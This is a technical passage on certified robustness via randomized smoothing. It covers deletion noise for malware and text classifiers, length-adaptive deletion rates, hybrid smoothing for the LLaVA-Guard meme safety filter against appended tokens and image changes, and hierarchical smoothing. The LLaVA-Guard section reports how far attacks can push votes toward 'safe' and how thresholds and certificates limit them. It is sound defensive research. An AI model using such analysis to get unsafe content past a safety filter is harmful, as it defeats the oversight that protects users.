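| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | C | D | E | F | blank |
| Altered | X | A | B | C | D | E | F |

All seven positions differ, so this one insertion has an ℓ0 length of 7. Masking with β = 0.9 covers at most six changed entries, so it cannot certify the prediction even if the vote is unanimous. In an article of several hundred words, a word inserted near the start changes hundreds of positions, far too many for masking or replacement noise to certify. Text added at the end is an exception because it fills only blank positions.

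Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, fits such changes better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The two strings above are at edit distance 1.

### Why deletion covers every kind of edit

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) smooths sequences by deleting each token independently with probability β and closing the gaps. For example, ABCDEF might become BDE, and so might XABCDEF if the noise deletes the X. Once the edited tokens have been deleted, the two strings produce the same noisy copies with the same probabilities.

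This is enough to bound the vote. Suppose the label has probability ρ on noisy copies of the original text and the attacker makes k edits of one kind:

| Attacker's edits | The label keeps at least |
|---|---|
| k insertions | β^k · ρ |
| k deletions | 1 − (1 − ρ)/β^k |
| k substitutions | ρ − (1 − β^k) |

If an attacker inserts k tokens, the noise deletes all of them with probability β^k, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original.

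Suppose the altered text replaces k tokens of the original. The noise deletes all k of those tokens from the original with probability β^k, so it produces a correctly labelled copy without them with probability at least ρ − (1 − β^k). Deleting the k substitutes from the altered text produces the same copies with the same probabilities.

If k tokens are deleted, the altered text behaves exactly like the original after the noise has already deleted those tokens. Dividing the previous bound by β^k gives the label's share in that case.

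Substitutions leave the label with the smallest share, and no mixture of k edits does worse. The prediction is therefore safe against r edits of any kind if

ρ − (1 − β^r) > 1/2,

so the certified radius is the largest whole number r below log(3/2 − ρ)/log β. Masking has the same formula, but there r counts only substitutions.

With β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, β^r must exceed 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and 0.9⁶ = 0.53, the radius is five edits of any kind. It rises to six if the attacker can only insert tokens, and to 21 if the attacker can only delete them.

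The published formulas for a single kind of edit are easy to apply in the wrong direction. They describe the edits that turn a neighbouring text into the given one, so the formula labelled "deletion" certifies the given text against insertions. The general formula does not depend on the direction.

Huang and colleagues derive their bound from the longest sequence that both texts can produce by deletion. They do not use the Neyman–Pearson argument because an exact likelihood ratio would have to count all the ways a long text can produce the same short noisy copy, and there are a huge number of them. Their bound is sound but not always the best possible, because it leaves out any probability the label gets from noisy copies that still contain an edited token.

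Deletion noise treats every position and token alike, so reversing a sequence or relabelling its vocabulary before applying the noise has the same effect as doing so afterwards. Like replacement noise, it therefore preserves the two-strand symmetry of DNA.

### Malware detection

Huang and colleagues tested deletion on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of a program and classifies it as harmless or malicious. Without noise, its accuracy on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, was 98.9%. The last column of this table follows from the radius formula with ρ = 1:

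| Deletion rate β | Accuracy | Median certified radius, in bytes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or near its maximum at every deletion rate, so the network's vote is typically almost unanimous even when only one byte in 200 is kept. The second dataset, VTFeed, was harder, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97% and to 86.9% at 99%.

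At a radius of 128 bytes, the best certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91%. Huang and colleagues also ran a standard set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with fewer edits than the certificate covers. But programs are long, and the median radius of 137 bytes is 0.06% of the file size. Four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tested made more edits than the certificate covers. The smoothed model still had the lowest attack success rate in four of the six cases.

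A detector can also favour one class. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed to label a program malicious, which raised the median radius for malicious programs to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large requires a threshold of about 5% of the votes.

Deletion had higher certified accuracy than masking at every radius when both used the same β, even though masking gives no guarantee against insertions or deletions. An analyst can also treat each machine instruction as one token. The radius then counts edited instructions, so changing several bytes within one instruction is a single edit.

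### Classifying text

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the certificate to more than two labels and applied it to words. If g is the gap between the two highest label probabilities, the radius is the largest whole number r with β^r ≥ 1 − g/2. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on shortened texts and compared deletion with RanMASK, which masks random words. The data covered news topics (AG-News), film reviews (IMDB), spam (SpamAssassin) and unreliable or satirical news (LUN and SatNews):

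| Data | Average words | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median radius, masking | Median radius, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

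The masking radius counts only substitutions, so masking and deletion certificates with the same radius give different guarantees. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the two methods by counting the texts that each certificate covers. On SatNews, at the same certified accuracy, deletion covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as masking.

Deletion's higher accuracy on the four datasets with longer texts is surprising, because deleting words is the same as masking them and then removing the mask symbols, which gives the base classifier less information. Huang and colleagues suspect that long runs of mask symbols make RoBERTa less accurate. If so, the advantage comes from this network rather than from the noise, and a network that learned to ignore the symbols should do at least as well with masking as with deletion. Deletion would still be about three times faster, because the network processes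 much shorter texts.

Film reviews have a small median radius because a single word such as "not" can reverse the sentiment. Whether an article is satire depends on more of the text, so the same number of edits is less likely to change the correct answer.

In tests against real attacks, deletion beat masking by up to 8.8 percentage points whenever the attack only substituted words or altered characters. Results were mixed against two attacks that also insert words. Under the Clare attack on AG-News, 67.9% of predictions stayed correct with deletion and 77.3% with masking. Each attack had a time limit, and the deletion model was faster, so it faced a stronger attack, with an average of 8,891 queries versus 4,253 for masking. This makes the results hard to interpret, but they show no sign that deletion is especially good at stopping insertions beyond its certified radius.

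### Letting the deletion rate depend on length

A deletion rate of 90% leaves 100 words of a 1,000-word review but only two words of a 20-word one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the rate for longer texts. For a text of n words, their simpler rule is

β(n) = the larger of β_min and 1 − k/n,

which leaves about k words of any text that is long enough. For film reviews they set β_min to 0.9 and k to 23. A 1,000-word review then has a deletion rate of 97.7%, and the largest number of substitutions that the certificate can cover rises from 6 to 29.

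Inserting a word now changes the deletion rate slightly, so the earlier proof no longer applies. Even when deletion removes all the edited words, the two texts produce a given noisy copy with different probabilities, whose ratio depends only on how many words remain. The new proof sorts the copies by that number and assigns the worst classifier's errors in order. A program then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r.

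Deletion tolerates variation in text length much better than Gaussian noise does, because the expected number of remaining words stays at k. For example, adding one word to a 1,000-word review hardly changes how many words remain.

A second version divides texts into groups by length and tunes the number of remaining words for each group. These are the accuracies and mean certified radii:

| Data | Fixed rate of 90% | Rate set by length | Rate tuned for each length group |
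|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The simple rule increases the mean radius by 14% to 32% with almost no loss of accuracy, and most of the increase comes from longer texts. Tuning gives much larger gains on the last two datasets, but most of that apparent gain comes from deleting more words. A fixed rate of 90% limits the radius to six edits, so the mean could never reach 12. Raising β_min to 95% in the simple rule gives a mean radius of 11.58 on SpamAssassin, with a higher accuracy of 97.7%. A fixed rate of 95% would therefore be a fairer baseline.

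### Why two certificates do not add up to one

A simple example of an input that pairs an image with text is an image with one yes/no field. Suppose the noise flips the field with probability 0.2 and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the image, and the top label has probability ρ = 0.9 under this noise. Flipping only the field cannot change the prediction, because the certificate for that change requires only ρ > 0.875. Nor can changing only the image by an ℓ2 distance of less than 1.28.

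An attacker who changes both the field and the image can succeed with a much smaller change to the image. The field has the attacker's value in 20% of the original's noisy copies. Suppose the base classifier errs on the half of those copies whose image noise points in the attacker's direction, which uses up the 10% error rate it is allowed. After the attack, the field has the attacker's value in 80% of the copies, and moving the image by r raises the fraction of these that are misclassified from one half to Φ(r). The wrong label's share is then 0.8 · Φ(r), which reaches one half at r = 0.32 and 72% at r = 1.28.

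*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) solves this joint problem exactly. When the noise on the text and the noise on the image are independent, the likelihood ratio of a noisy pair is the product of the text's ratio and the image's ratio. The worst classifier ranks pairs by this product. Setting a separate limit on each factor would give a different region, which is why the separate certificates do not cover the joint attack.

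For a given altered text and an image change of length r, the calculation is as follows:

1. For every possible noisy text z, compute γ(z), its probability after the attack divided by its probability before.
2. Find the threshold t at which the pairs with a combined ratio of at most t have total probability ρ. This means solving Σ P(z) · Φ( r/(2σ) + σ(log t − log γ(z))/r ) = ρ, where P(z) is the probability of z before the attack.
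3. Compute the probability of the same pairs after the attack. The sum is the same, except that it uses the text probabilities after the attack and has −r/(2σ) in place of r/(2σ). The result is the smallest share that the label can keep.

There is always exactly one such t. With discrete noise alone, the ratio takes only a few values, and the worst classifier usually has to split a group of outcomes that share the same ratio. The Gaussian noise makes the ratio vary continuously, which removes these ties. The vote can only get worse as r grows, so we only need to check the largest permitted change to the image. With replacement noise on the text, one calculation covers every altered text with the same number of changed tokens.

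### A safety filter for memes

The main experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a model that takes a text and an image together and labels the pair safe or unsafe. Delattre and colleagues collected 400 memes whose text and image the model labelled safe separately but unsafe together, so a certificate for either part alone would be of little use. The attacker can append tokens to the text and change the image within an ℓ2 radius to get an unsafe pair labelled safe.

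They replaced tokens in the appended part with probability 0.25 and added Gaussian noise to the image, followed by a denoiser. These are averages over 100 memes on which at least one method certified something:

| Noise | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The 3.76 applies when the attacker appends one token, so the bottom row does not guarantee robustness to both figures at once. With three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0. When the attacker could replace any token in the prompt, the average text radius fell from 1.02 with text noise alone to 0.33 with both noises. Noise on the whole prompt also lowers accuracy far more than noise on the appended part alone. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed filter was 34% accurate when the noise covered the whole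 prompt and 94% when it covered only the appended part.

These radii depend heavily on the decision threshold. The filter labels a pair unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies get that label, the same threshold that Chen and colleagues used for text prompts. In the Gaussian formula, this adds 3.9σ to the radius from a majority vote. At σ = 1, a model that flags only half of the noisy copies would have an image radius of 3.9, whereas a majority vote would certify nothing. Because the threshold is so low, false alarms are the main concern, as they are with text prompts.

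The threshold also matters a lot against an attack designed for the smoothed filter. Within the certified limits, the attack raised the average share of "safe" votes to 74%, which would win a majority vote but is far below the 99.995% needed to defeat this filter.

Delattre and colleagues also compared their method with MMCert, a 2024 method that hides random parts of the text and image. Keeping half of each lowered the average share of "unsafe" votes to 12%, and they report that no example passed the threshold. But 12% is about 2,600 times the threshold of 0.0046%, so they cannot have applied the same test to both methods. Their conclusion still seems right, because when each part is hidden with probability one half, a masking certificate for even one changed part requires ρ above 0.5, whatever the threshold. If the meaning depends on both one word and one region of the image, it is lost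 when either is hidden.

The certificate also works for tabular data. On a census dataset with numerical and categorical columns, a linear classifier had a certified accuracy above 30% at a radius of 1.9 in the standardized numerical columns when the categories were fixed. With two changed categories, no prediction had a certificate beyond a radius of 0.75.

Running the model takes most of the time. Computing the full range of joint guarantees took about 500 seconds per meme on one H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Coverage is also narrow, since only 7.5% of the 1,680 examples in a broader safety benchmark were unsafe only when the image and text were combined. On those examples, the average guarantees were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

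### Noise on a random subset of the input

Some attackers control only part of an input, such as a few accounts in a social network or a few pixels of a photograph. Gaussian noise on the whole input needlessly blurs the parts that such an attacker cannot reach. Masking hides whole accounts or pixels, even if the attacker can change them only slightly.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) combines the two approaches. In its threat model, the attacker may change at most r entities, such as pixels or nodes, by at most ε in total. The method selects each entity with probability β and adds Gaussian noise only to the selected ones. The base classifier's input also indicates which entities were selected.

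The noise selects all r changed entities with probability β^r. Otherwise, at least one changed entity remains visible without noise, and the worst classifier can be right on every such copy of the original and wrong on every such copy of the altered input. Removing these cases leaves a label probability of

q = (ρ − 1 + β^r)/β^r

among the copies in which the noise covers every changed entity. The ordinary Gaussian argument applies to those copies, and the prediction is safe if

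ε < σ( Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2β^r)) ).

For β = 0.85 and ρ = 0.95, this gives:

| Changed entities | Certified ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34σ |
| 2 | 0.98σ |
| 3 | 0.50σ |
| 4 | none |

Ordinary Gaussian noise would certify 1.64σ at the same ρ, for any number of changed entities. Masking would certify up to three changed entities at the same β and ρ, with no limit on ε. Selecting entities and adding noise to them is therefore worse than either alternative at equal ρ. It can do better only by raising ρ, which is possible because some entities stay clean and the noisy ones still carry information.

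In experiments by Scholten and colleagues, the combined noise generally reached a higher certified accuracy than masking or full noise at the same ordinary accuracy. They tested image classification on CIFAR-10, with up to three changed pixels and ε = 0.35, and node classification on Cora-ML, with one attacked paper that could lose up to 40 words. For Cora-ML, they replaced the Gaussian noise with sparsity-aware noise. Selection rates of 0.85 for CIFAR-10 and 0.81 for Cora-ML worked well. On some graph tasks, marking the noisy nodes for the classifier also improved the results considerably.

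The proof works with any noise applied independently to each matrix entry, and it adds almost no computation. If the noise selects entities independently at the same rate, it is also symmetric under reordering of the entities. With Gaussian noise on the selected points of a point cloud, it is symmetric under rotation too, so this design could suit a laser scan in which a few points are wrong.

The method needs a believable limit on both the number of changed entities and the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.35 allows a change of about 30 brightness steps in each of the nine colour values of three pixels. Someone who can alter three pixels can usually change them completely, so masking is the better defence. A limit on the size of the change is more natural for a handful of faulty sensors with a known range of error, or for accounts that can add and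 remove only a limited amount of text before a moderator notices.
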